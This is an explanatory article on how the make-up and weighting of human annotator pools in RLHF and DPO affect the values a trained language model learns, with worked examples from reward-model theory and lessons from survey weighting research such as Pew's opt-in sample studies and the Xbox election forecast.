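# How the choice of stratification variables in annotator pools shapes the values a model learns

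## What is an annotator pool, and what does it mean to stratify one?

To build a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, companies first train a language model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly. They then adjust the model to give answers people want. Much of the data for this second stage has come from people who read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. These people are called annotators, or raters, and all those whose judgements enter a training dataset make up its annotator pool.

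No pool contains everybody. A developer who wants the pool to stand for some larger group has to pick the characteristics on which the two should match: perhaps age, sex and ethnicity, perhaps also education, religion or politics. To stratify a pool is to pick those characteristics and then recruit or weight people accordingly. (Survey statisticians often use the word more narrowly, for sampling separately within each group. Here it covers weighting after the fact as well.)

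### From one judgement to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and the latest sources are worth checking. The participant preferred the second answer.

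The record of that choice is a preference pair: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The chosen answer may still be bad, since the annotator only has to judge it better than the other. Anthropic's interface also let workers mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as either-or choices of equal weight. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had each annotator rank between four and nine answers, which saves effort because a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. In the standard form of the method, the record contains nothing about the annotator, so the training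 process does not receive the person's age, schooling or politics.

The developer next trains a reward model on the pairs, usually by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, a score for the answer. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The wider the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The reward model can then score answers no annotator has seen. Ouyang and colleagues fitted theirs to rankings for about 33,000 training prompts, then used it to score all the answers their language model produced in the next stage. In that stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.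 The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. This makes the chosen answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training. Both methods fit the recorded choices by minimising a loss, a formula for how far the predictions are from those choices.

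When annotators choose between two answers to a factual question, such as one about the South African presidency, it hardly matters who they are, since most people who check the fact will pick the same answer. They will not all pick the same answer when the question is about assisted dying, or about how blunt to be with someone in grief, so the training data will reflect the preferences of the particular mix of people in the pool.

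### Who the annotators have been

In the early 2020s developers published short demographic tables about their annotators. They are history now, but they show how such pools came about.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better (the soft cut-off was 75% agreement), and to write good answers to delicate prompts. The researchers also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech, explaining that the law kept them from hiring on demographic criteria. OpenAI thus matched the pool to its own researchers' judgement more deliberately than to any population.

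Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had at least an undergraduate degree. With only 19 respondents, each person accounts for about five percentage points, so these figures give a rough outline at best. OpenAI's annotators had been quite different two years earlier, for a project on summarising text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes them as more likely to be White and American.

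Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward model had merely learned the quirks of individual annotators. They split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly less than the 72.4% for annotators whose judgements it had trained on. But the unseen group had come through the same vendors and the same screening, so the test doesn't show how well the model predicts the choices of people whom those vendors and that screening would have excluded.

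Anthropic recruited American workers on Upwork and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Early in the project, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues reviewed these prolific workers' writing and kept the ones they liked, which left a "select" group of around 30. Every comparison counted equally, so someone who did fifty times as many comparisons as another worker had fifty times the influence. Headcounts therefore describe such a pool poorly. Of the 28 select workers in the demographic survey, 20 had a college or graduate degree and none was 55 or older.

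OpenAI's 2022 survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. Anthropic's covered gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability. Neither reported on politics or religion.

Developers have since become less forthcoming. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may reflect stricter criteria. Of the 34 points for what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The index's criteria for human-made data cover only the main sources, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections, so a company could score full marks without publishing any annotator's age,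 education or politics.

Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. He adds that nobody outside the companies knows how much the latest models rely on human judgements and how much on judgements by other AI systems. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) point out in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that users have no way of knowing who the annotators were or what outlook their choices reflected.

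### Quotas and weights

*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its dialogue model of the same name, acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the crowdworkers. It mentions two possible remedies, "even broader recruiting" and "some type of statistical estimation". These are the two basic tools of stratification, and both require first defining a target population, the people whose judgements the pool is meant to represent.

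The target population might be the adults of one country, the users of a product, or everyone the product affects, and choosing among them is not a statistical matter. Ouyang and colleagues list several such groups and do not claim that their annotators or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences. They also suggest that when a text mostly affects a minority, a developer may want to give that minority's judgements more than proportional weight.

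A stratification variable is a characteristic on which the designer makes the pool match the target. A cell is one combination of values of these variables, such as women over 55 with a degree. The number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. Two age bands, two sexes and two levels of education make eight cells, and adding a question about religion with five possible answers makes forty.

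A pool of 1,000 people might be 80% under 45 when only half of the target population is. Recruiters can prevent this mismatch before collection by setting a quota, which is the number of people they must find in each group. Here they would need 500 from each, and would turn younger volunteers away once those 500 places were full. Poststratification corrects the mismatch after collection. It keeps the same 1,000 people and gives each a weight equal to their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool.

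| | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People in the pool | 800 | 200 |
| Share of the pool | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the target | 50% | 50% |
| Weight per person | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Weighted count | 500 | 500 |

Suppose that 60% of the younger people and 30% of the older ones prefer answer A to answer B. A wins with 54% in the raw pool but loses with 45% after weighting. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) states the general rule that a population's answer is the sum of the groups' answers, each multiplied by that group's share of the population. The rule holds only if the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone.

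Both remedies give the older half its due share, but each has a drawback. Quotas take more money and time, since older annotators may be hard to find. Weights reduce precision, because half of the result now rests on 200 people instead of 500. Statisticians express this loss as a smaller effective sample size. Weighting also can't represent a group that is missing from the pool. Anthropic's select group had nobody over 54 among its survey respondents, so no weights could make it represent that quarter of the population. The table is also based on the number of people, while a group's influence on training depends on how many comparisons it makes. If the older annotators each did half as many comparisons as the younger ones, they would still have less than their due share of influence under these weights.

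Poststratification needs the population share of every cell, which is often unavailable. A statistical office may publish how many adults are over 45 and how many have a degree, and a pollster may publish how many attend religious services, even if nobody has published the three in combination. Raking needs only the separate totals. The analyst weights the pool to match the population's age distribution, then adjusts the weights to match education, which slightly disturbs the age match, and repeats these adjustments until all the totals match at once. Raking doesn't adjust for combinations, so a raked pool can have the right number of older people and the right number of graduates but the wrong number of older graduates. A third method, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), keeps the cells and uses a statistical model to estimate those with few annotators.

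### Matched on what?

The variables in these examples are mostly demographic: age, sex, ethnicity, education, region. They describe a person's position in society, and official statistics usually give their shares in the population. Attitudinal variables describe what a person thinks or cares about, such as political leaning, religiosity, moral outlook or trust in technology. They are more closely related to the judgements that annotators make, but a designer generally has to take the population figures from opinion surveys, which have their own errors. The distinction is not sharp. For example, some countries' censuses ask which religion people belong to, but how much religion matters to them is an attitudinal variable.

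A pool can match a population well on one variable and badly on another. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compared 324 American crowdworkers, whose job was to provoke a model into harmful answers, with census figures. The workers were 79% White, compared with 75.8% of the population, but 66% had a college degree, compared with 32.9% of the population. Weighting the pool by race would have changed almost nothing, while weighting it by education would have halved each graduate's influence and roughly doubled everyone else's.

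The survey at least recorded education, so the gap was visible. Wu and Bodhwani observe that people with similar demographic backgrounds still differ in their preferences, and a demographic table cannot show those differences. Suppose two developers each recruit 1,000 people, half of them under 45 and half of them women, as in the target population. In the first pool, 20% attend religious services every week. In the second, 50% do, because of where the recruiter advertised. On a question about assisted dying, 70% of weekly attenders and 40% of the others prefer the more cautious of two answers, regardless of age or sex. As a result, 46% of the first pool prefer the cautious answer, compared with 55% of the second.

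Each developer can truthfully describe its pool as representative by age and sex, and further weighting on those variables would not make the pools more alike, because they already match on both. Religiosity is a left-out dimension here, meaning a characteristic that affects judgements but is missing from the design. A reward model trained on the majority view in one pool would favour the answer that the majority in the other pool rejects. How much the choice of stratification variables matters depends on how often real pools differ in this way and how much of the difference survives training.

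## How does the mix of annotators enter the trained model?

The make-up of the annotator pool affects the trained model even though preference pairs do not identify the annotators. Training fits scores to how often annotators chose one answer over another, which depends on who the annotators were.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

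P(annotator chooses answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have the same score, an annotator has a 50% chance of choosing answer 1. That chance rises to 73% if answer 1 scores one point higher, and to 88% if it scores two points higher. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

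For a single recorded choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the annotator chose:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of these losses.

Every comparison counts once in that sum. A developer who wants some people to count for more can put a weight on each annotator. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, did so on the PRISM data with a loss of this form:

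L = (1/W) × Σᵢ wᵢ × (1/Nᵢ) × Σⱼ lossᵢⱼ

Here i indexes the annotators and j indexes the comparisons that annotator i made. Annotator i has weight wᵢ and made Nᵢ comparisons, and W is the sum of all the weights. Sana and colleagues took their weights from a lottery designed for choosing citizens' assemblies, but weights from poststratification or raking could be used instead.

Repeating an annotator's judgements in the training data has the same effect as weighting them. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) does this for under-represented annotators, so the judgements of someone with a weight of 2 appear twice. Two copies of a judgement add as much to the training loss as one copy with a weight of 2, so the choice between copying and weighting is a practical one.

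### A worked example

Suppose that everyone in a pool judges the same two answers, and that a weighted share p of them chooses answer 1. If g is the gap between the two scores, the average loss is

L(g) = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − p, so the loss is smallest where σ(g) = p, which means

g = log(p / (1 − p))

This quantity is the log-odds of the share p, so two pools with the same p give the same scores, regardless of who is in them.

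Suppose the pool consists of two groups. In group A, 80% of annotators choose answer 1, and in group B, 30% do. A pool that is 80% A and 20% B gives p = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The table shows this pool and two others. Its last two columns show how often the trained language model would give answer 1 rather than answer 2 if it started out giving each equally often.

| Pool (A/B) | Share choosing answer 1 | Fitted gap | Output, weak push | Output, strong push |
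|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.70 | +0.85 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 50/50 | 0.55 | +0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 20/80 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |

The preferred answer flips when group A falls below 40% of the pool, even though nobody in either group changes their mind between the rows.

The output columns use a formula from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) for the ideal end point of training. Training multiplies the model's original odds of giving answer 1 by e^(βg), where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. With β = 1, the model reproduces the pool's proportions. The last column uses β = 10, which corresponds to the setting in Sana and colleagues' DPO runs. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the direction of the effect holds generally. Halpern and colleagues note that a strong push can turn a small gap between scores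 into a large shift in what the model writes.

The same change to a pool can therefore greatly alter the model's outputs or barely affect them. With the strong push, reducing group A from 45% to 35% of the pool takes answer 1 from 73% of outputs to 27%, while reducing it from 90% to 80% leaves answer 1 above 99.9%. Some developers replace several annotators' judgements with the majority's choice before training, in which case the 80/20 and 50/50 pools would normally produce identical data.

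A real reward model has to score many answers to many prompts with one set of parameters. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training still recovers the share of the pool that prefers each answer in every pair, as long as the model can produce scores that fit all those shares at once. Otherwise, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for simple reward models, the fitted model can rank an answer lower even when every annotator prefers it. The proof relies on specially constructed cases and gives no estimate of how common they are.

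### Comparisons count, not people

The unweighted loss gives unplanned extra weight to annotators who make more comparisons, as happened with Anthropic's workers. If a pool has 50 people from group A and 50 from group B, and each person in A makes 40 comparisons while each person in B makes 10, the dataset holds 2,000 judgements from A and 500 from B. The reward model will learn the +0.85 of the 80/20 pool instead of the +0.20 expected from the equal headcount.

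How the developer processes the data can add to the imbalance. PRISM's annotators scored several answers at each turn of a conversation, and Sana and colleagues paired every two answers that had different scores. An annotator who gave four answers four different scores supplied six pairs at that turn, while one who scored all four alike supplied none. This produced 57,750 pairs from 1,394 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts only 27,172 comparisons in the same dataset.

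Dividing by Nᵢ, as in the weighted loss above, removes the imbalance, a principle Sana and colleagues describe as "one person, one voice". It also adds some noise, because a hasty click from a person who made only one comparison counts as much as a hundred careful judgements from someone else. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead equalised the number of ratings from each group they compared.

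All these corrections require a record of who made each judgement. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows formally that reweighting can affect the model only by changing the proportions of choices on each question, and that its possible effects depend on whether the weights may differ from person to person. Anthropic's public preference data do not link judgements to individual annotators, according to Zhang and colleagues, so nobody outside the company can reweight them by annotator.

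In those data and in PRISM, only one annotator judged each prompt, so the reward model has no direct record of what share of a pool preferred an answer. It approximates that share by generalising across different people's choices on similar prompts. What it learns about a given kind of prompt therefore depends on the mix of annotators who judged prompts of that kind. This mix can vary by topic, especially where annotators choose their own topics, as they did in PRISM.

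### When a variable matters

With two groups, the error that a skewed pool introduces into p is a simple product:

p in the pool − p in the target = (A's share of the pool − A's share of the target) × (A's rate of choosing answer 1 − B's rate)

If the target population is half A and half B, the 80/20 pool has an error of 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, the difference between 0.70 and 0.55. The error is zero if either factor is zero, so a stratification variable can matter only if the groups it separates disagree about the answers and their shares in the pool differ from their shares in the target. For example, weighting by sex has no effect on prompts where men and women choose alike.

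Moderate differences between groups produce small errors. If group A is over-represented by 10 percentage points and the groups are 20 points apart, p moves by two points. This changes the preferred answer only where opinion is almost evenly divided.

The two answers must also differ on the point people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that speaks to their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both answers are secular, religious and non-religious annotators will choose between them based on warmth or length, and the two groups will probably choose each answer at similar rates. Weighting annotators by religion then can't teach the model anything about religious replies.

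Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people for them, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had prepared three of the answers by hand, two at opposite ends of some dimension of values and one in between. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

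The analysis focused on two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular ones. The other contrasts "survival" values, or concern for economic and physical security, with "self-expression" values, or concern for individual autonomy. In all five countries, substantial numbers of people leaned towards each combination of these values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' answers in English fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covers only 41% of the human preference scores.

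For training data, the variety that matters is within the set of answers an annotator sees. When the researchers drew four answers from a model independently, as is usual, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. Asking a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

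In a training experiment, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge pick, in each comparison, the answer closer to a given value, such as traditional values. This simulates the extreme case of a pool in which every annotator wants the same thing. They then trained Llama models on these choices with several methods, including DPO. When the choices were between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained models beat their untrained versions on the chosen value about as often as chance would predict. With the deliberately varied answers, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same AI judge labelled the data and graded the results, the experiment tests whether models can learn the preference, but is weaker evidence of how large the change would seem to people.

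Replacing the entire pool would have made little difference on these values, because the answers gave annotators so little to choose between. Finding no effect from rebalancing is therefore ambiguous, since the groups may agree or the answers may have been too similar to reveal a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used the varied-answer method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, so the shares for those prompts are directly visible.

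### A vote without strengths

The worked example had only two answers. With more, the reward model must place them all on one scale, and it matters how that scale summarizes the pool's preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scale is not an average of how much each answer is worth to each person.

They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' judgements but is not an input to the reward model. This includes an annotator's identity and all of their characteristics, even those the developer used to stratify the pool.

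When choices depend on hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. If the scores predict that an answer wins less often than it does, raising its score reduces the loss. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate must therefore equal its actual win rate in the pool. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking by score and ranking by Borda count give the same order.

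Siththaranjan and colleagues use a chatbot that advises on college admissions to illustrate how a learned reward can differ from the average value to users. Some users qualify for a Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students, but perhaps 80% come from high-income families and would rather read about something else. Suppose that hearing about the grant is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to each of the others. The average value is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so mentioning the grant is beneficial overall. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it low.

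Stratifying by income would not help here if the target population is the chatbot's customers, because the pool already matches them. Representative weights count each group in proportion to its share of the target population, regardless of how much its members have at stake. A developer who wants the stakes to count has to give low-income students more than their proportional weight, as OpenAI's researchers suggested for texts that mostly affect a minority, or collect more detailed data than annotators' choices.

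Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine which answer has the higher average value from comparisons alone, even unlimited ones, because a choice shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous either-or votes cannot even distinguish a pool split between two firm camps from one in which everyone is unsure. The Borda ranking and the ranking by average value do agree if hidden differences between people scatter the value of every answer in the same way, independently for each answer. That condition seems unlikely to hold on questions that divide people by religion or politics, since the disagreement there is concentrated on particular answers.

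The merits of the Borda rule are debatable. It favours answers that are acceptable to many over answers that some people love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues report the standard complaint that this rewards blandness, but Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that letting the most extreme preferences dominate could be quite dangerous. They also point out that the rule gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants a favourite answer to win may do best by marking down its strongest rival.

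### Does DPO escape the problem?

DPO uses the same loss but replaces an answer's score with the proportional rise in the answer's probability during training. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with plentiful data, this implied score also ranks answers by Borda count.

The result therefore depends on which alternatives happen to be in the data, however much data there is. In one of the paper's examples, a population consists of two equally large types of people. Answer 2 narrowly beats answer 1 in direct comparison and has the higher average value, but answer 1 does better against a third answer, winning about 57% of the time to answer 2's 52%. With the same people and weights, DPO favours answer 2 when the third answer makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, but favours answer 1 when it makes up 4%.

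In another example, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average value than medium ones, but DPO ranks the medium ones first.

To see how often such reversals could occur with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each response option. Changing how often each option was compared altered the Borda ranking on 306 questions, about 20%, and the top choice on 136. These figures depend on an assumed model of how people choose, and they come from survey options rather than chatbot answers.

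Better records about annotators help to a limited extent. If the developer knows which judgements came from the same person, even two per person allow an approximate correction to DPO. If people of every type judge every pair, the developer can recover the model that is best by average value. But Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that does this directly must ignore all the pairs on which the types disagree. Learning a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores makes use of those pairs, but requires training and storing more models.

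A test of the agreement-only method on Llama-3-8B used three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Ordinary DPO ranked answers in line with the average value in 67.4% of test cases, and the corrected version did so in 71.7%. The improvement was modest, and the method required judgements from every type on every pair, which few datasets contain.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the usual reward model as the preferences of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices, and they calculate how badly real users could fare, on average, under a model trained to please that user. If the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently, the worst-case loss in average value for RLHF and DPO has no upper limit. These bounds come from contrived populations, and typical losses may be far smaller. But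 when each person contributes only one comparison, every training method loses some value in the worst case, even with a perfectly representative pool.

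## What has survey research learned about choosing weighting variables?

Pollsters chose weighting variables long before AI developers did. They too start with whoever agrees to take part, then weight the answers to make the sample resemble a population. But pollsters regularly find out how far off they were, because an election or a large government survey supplies the true figure.

### A useful variable predicts two things

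Much of the theory concerns nonresponse, where some of the people approached do not answer. *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) sets out the main rule, that weighting by a variable can remove much bias only if the variable predicts both who takes part and what they answer. These conditions correspond to the two factors in the product formula for a skewed annotator pool.

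Weighting also changes how much a result would differ by chance from one sample to the next (its variance). The two conditions give four cases, and the table shows what usually happens in each.

| | Variable barely predicts answers | Variable predicts answers well |
|---|---|---|
| Barely predicts who takes part | No change in bias or variance | Same bias, lower variance |
| Predicts who takes part well | Same bias, higher variance | Lower bias, lower variance |

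The bottom-left case is the one to avoid. If few car owners sign up as annotators, but they judge chatbot answers just as other people do, the imbalance does not bias the result. Weighting by car ownership would only make the result less precise, because it gives a small number of car owners a large influence.

In the right-hand column, variance can fall because weighting removes one source of chance. If two groups disagree strongly, a sample that happens to contain a few too many people from one of them gives a noticeably different result, and weighting corrects that imbalance. Little and Vartivarian therefore recommend looking first for variables that predict the answers. It also helps if a variable predicts who takes part, but one that predicts only participation just adds noise.

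Weighting on a variable that meets both conditions removes all the bias only if, within each cell, the people who take part answer as those who stay away would. If they don't, weighting can even move the result further from the truth.

### What weights cost in precision

The statistician Leslie Kish devised a simple formula for the loss of precision. In terms of the weights w, the effective sample size is

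n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the earlier pool of 1,000, each of the 800 people under 45 had a weight of 0.625, and each of the 200 older people had a weight of 2.5. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640, so the weighted pool is about as precise as 640 people with equal weights. For a result near 50%, the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

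The loss compounds as variables are added. If the pool had the same 80/20 imbalance on a second, unrelated variable, weighting on both would reduce the effective sample size to 410. A third such variable would reduce it to 262.

Uneven workloads have a similar effect even without deliberate weights. In the pool where 50 people make 40 comparisons each and another 50 make 10 each, the 100 annotators provide about as much information as 74 who contribute equally, if the differences between people are what matter.

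Kish's formula assumes that the weighting variable is unrelated to the answers, so it overstates the loss of precision when the variable predicts them well. In the earlier example, where 60% of the younger people and 30% of the older ones preferred answer A, the weighted result is as precise as a simple random sample of about 730 people. If the figures were 95% and 5%, it would be as precise as a simple random sample of about 3,400, because most of the disagreement would be between the two age groups, and the weights make each group's share match the population exactly.

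### Pew's comparison of variables and methods

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), the American polling organisation Pew Research Center compared the effect of changing the weighting variables with the effect of changing the statistical method. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for an online survey panel, much as annotators sign up for a work platform. Three companies each supplied more than 10,000 interviews in June and July 2016, using the same questionnaire and demographic quotas.

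Pew used two sets of weighting variables. The first included age, sex, education, race and Hispanic ethnicity, and region. The second added party identification, ideology, voter registration and whether the person identified as an evangelical Christian. No government survey measures all of these, so Pew built an artificial population from census data, using a statistical model to fill in the missing characteristics from other surveys.

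Pew tested three basic methods (raking, matching and propensity weighting) and four combinations of them, applying each procedure to random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people. Matching draws 1,500 people from the artificial population, finds the most similar respondent for each, and discards the remaining respondents. Propensity weighting estimates how strongly each kind of person is over- or under-represented and weights them accordingly.

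To measure accuracy, Pew compared the weighted results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, on topics such as home ownership, smoking, volunteering and voting. Before weighting, the average bias was 8.4 percentage points. Pew gives these averages for raking, which were the same at every sample size:

| Adjustment | Average bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
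| Raking on demographics and political variables | 6.3 |
| Best result from any method | 6.0 |

Weighting on the political variables as well as demographics reduced the average bias by 1.4 points more than weighting on demographics alone. Replacing raking with a more complex method never reduced it by more than another 0.3 points. Even the best procedure removed only about 30% of the original bias. Pew attributes this to differences between the volunteers and other Americans that none of the nine variables captured, which is the problem of left-out dimensions.

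Interviewing more people did little to improve accuracy. With raking on all the variables, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people reduced the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias stayed at 6.3 points. The best procedure at 8,000 was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best at 2,000. A developer who quadruples an annotator pool by recruiting more of the same kinds of people should expect a similar result.

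Results differed widely from the average depending on the topic. The samples contained far too many voters and volunteers, and the share who said they had voted in 2014 was 32 points too high. The overall bias on political engagement was 22.3 points before weighting. Weighting on demographics removed 2.9 points and adding political variables removed another 8.8, leaving 10.6. Neither set of variables made much difference to the bias on family composition and other personal characteristics.

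Weighting made the results on personal finances worse. The volunteers were poorer than the general population but also better educated. Weighting reduced the influence of graduates, who tend to be better off, so the weighted sample looked even poorer. The two imbalances had partly offset each other, and the weights corrected only one. Adding political variables increased the error, because registered voters also tend to be better off and the samples had too many of them. Pew suggests including a direct measure of people's economic situation.

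Some of the questions were about opinions, which are more like an annotator's judgements. Adding the political variables lowered support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, from 51% to 46%, and for legalising marijuana from 61% to 58%. But the share who said the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests stayed at 72%. Pew could not prove that the new figures were more accurate, since nobody knows the true ones, but it judged them more in line with other polls of the time.

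A five-point shift can have a large effect in training if it crosses 50%. Suppose views of the health law translated directly into choices between a favourable answer and a critical one. Under the idealised formula with a strong push (β = 10), a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give the favourable one 60% of the time after training on the first set of weights, but 17% after training on the second.

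### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Weighting on many variables produces sparse cells and very uneven weights, which multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is designed to handle. In its best-known demonstration, *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) asked users of Microsoft's Xbox games console how they would vote in the 2012 American presidential election. Of the 345,858 people who took part over 45 days, 93% were men, compared with 47% of voters, and 65% were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

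The researchers knew each person's sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Combining all the categories gave 176,256 cells, with about two respondents per cell on average. Many cells were therefore empty, and simple poststratification would have had no answers to weight in those cells.

The first step of MRP is to fit a regression model that predicts a person's answer from their characteristics. The model adds up the effects of each category the person belongs to on the log-odds scale, which the Bradley-Terry model also uses. Suppose that in a model of support for Obama, the baseline is 0.2, being a woman adds 0.3, being over 65 subtracts 0.4 and being a Democrat adds 2.0. The total for Democratic women over 65 is 2.1, which corresponds to 89% support. The model can make this prediction even if none of these women took part in the survey, because it estimates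 each effect from everyone in that category.

"Multilevel" refers to how the model treats small categories. It pulls each effect towards zero, and pulls harder when there are few respondents. A handful of people with strong views in Wyoming therefore aren't enough to give the state a large estimated effect, while the estimate for a state with thousands of respondents depends mostly on their answers.

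The second step applies ordinary poststratification to the model's prediction for each cell. Wang and colleagues took the cell sizes from 2008 exit poll interviews with 101,638 people, so that someone could in principle have made the same forecast before the 2012 election. On the day before the vote, their estimate of Obama's share was 0.6 percentage points from the result. The average error across the states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points.

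Pew had left MRP out of its comparison because the method needs a separate model for every question. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* describes a later, smaller test on the four benchmarks with the largest initial biases. For the country as a whole, MRP and raking removed the same amount of bias. For Hispanic Americans, MRP's estimate of the share who had voted in 2012 was 12 points closer to the benchmark than raking's, and its margin of error was about 4 points instead of 7. Raking was more accurate for some other groups, including White people.

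The advantage for Hispanic people came largely from adjusting for voter registration and ethnicity in combination. Before weighting, the share of registered voters was 17 points too high overall but 36 points too high among Hispanic people. Raking corrected the overall share but not the share among Hispanic people. When Pew raked on registration within each racial and ethnic group, most of the difference between the methods on this question disappeared.

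Andrew Gelman, a statistician and co-author of the Xbox study, replied to Pew's original report in a 2018 blog post, *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis...* He agrees that variables matter more than methods, but argues that a better method lets the analyst use more variables. With raking, adjusting only for separate totals may miss important combinations of variables, while adjusting for many combinations makes the weights very noisy. MRP makes this trade-off less severe.

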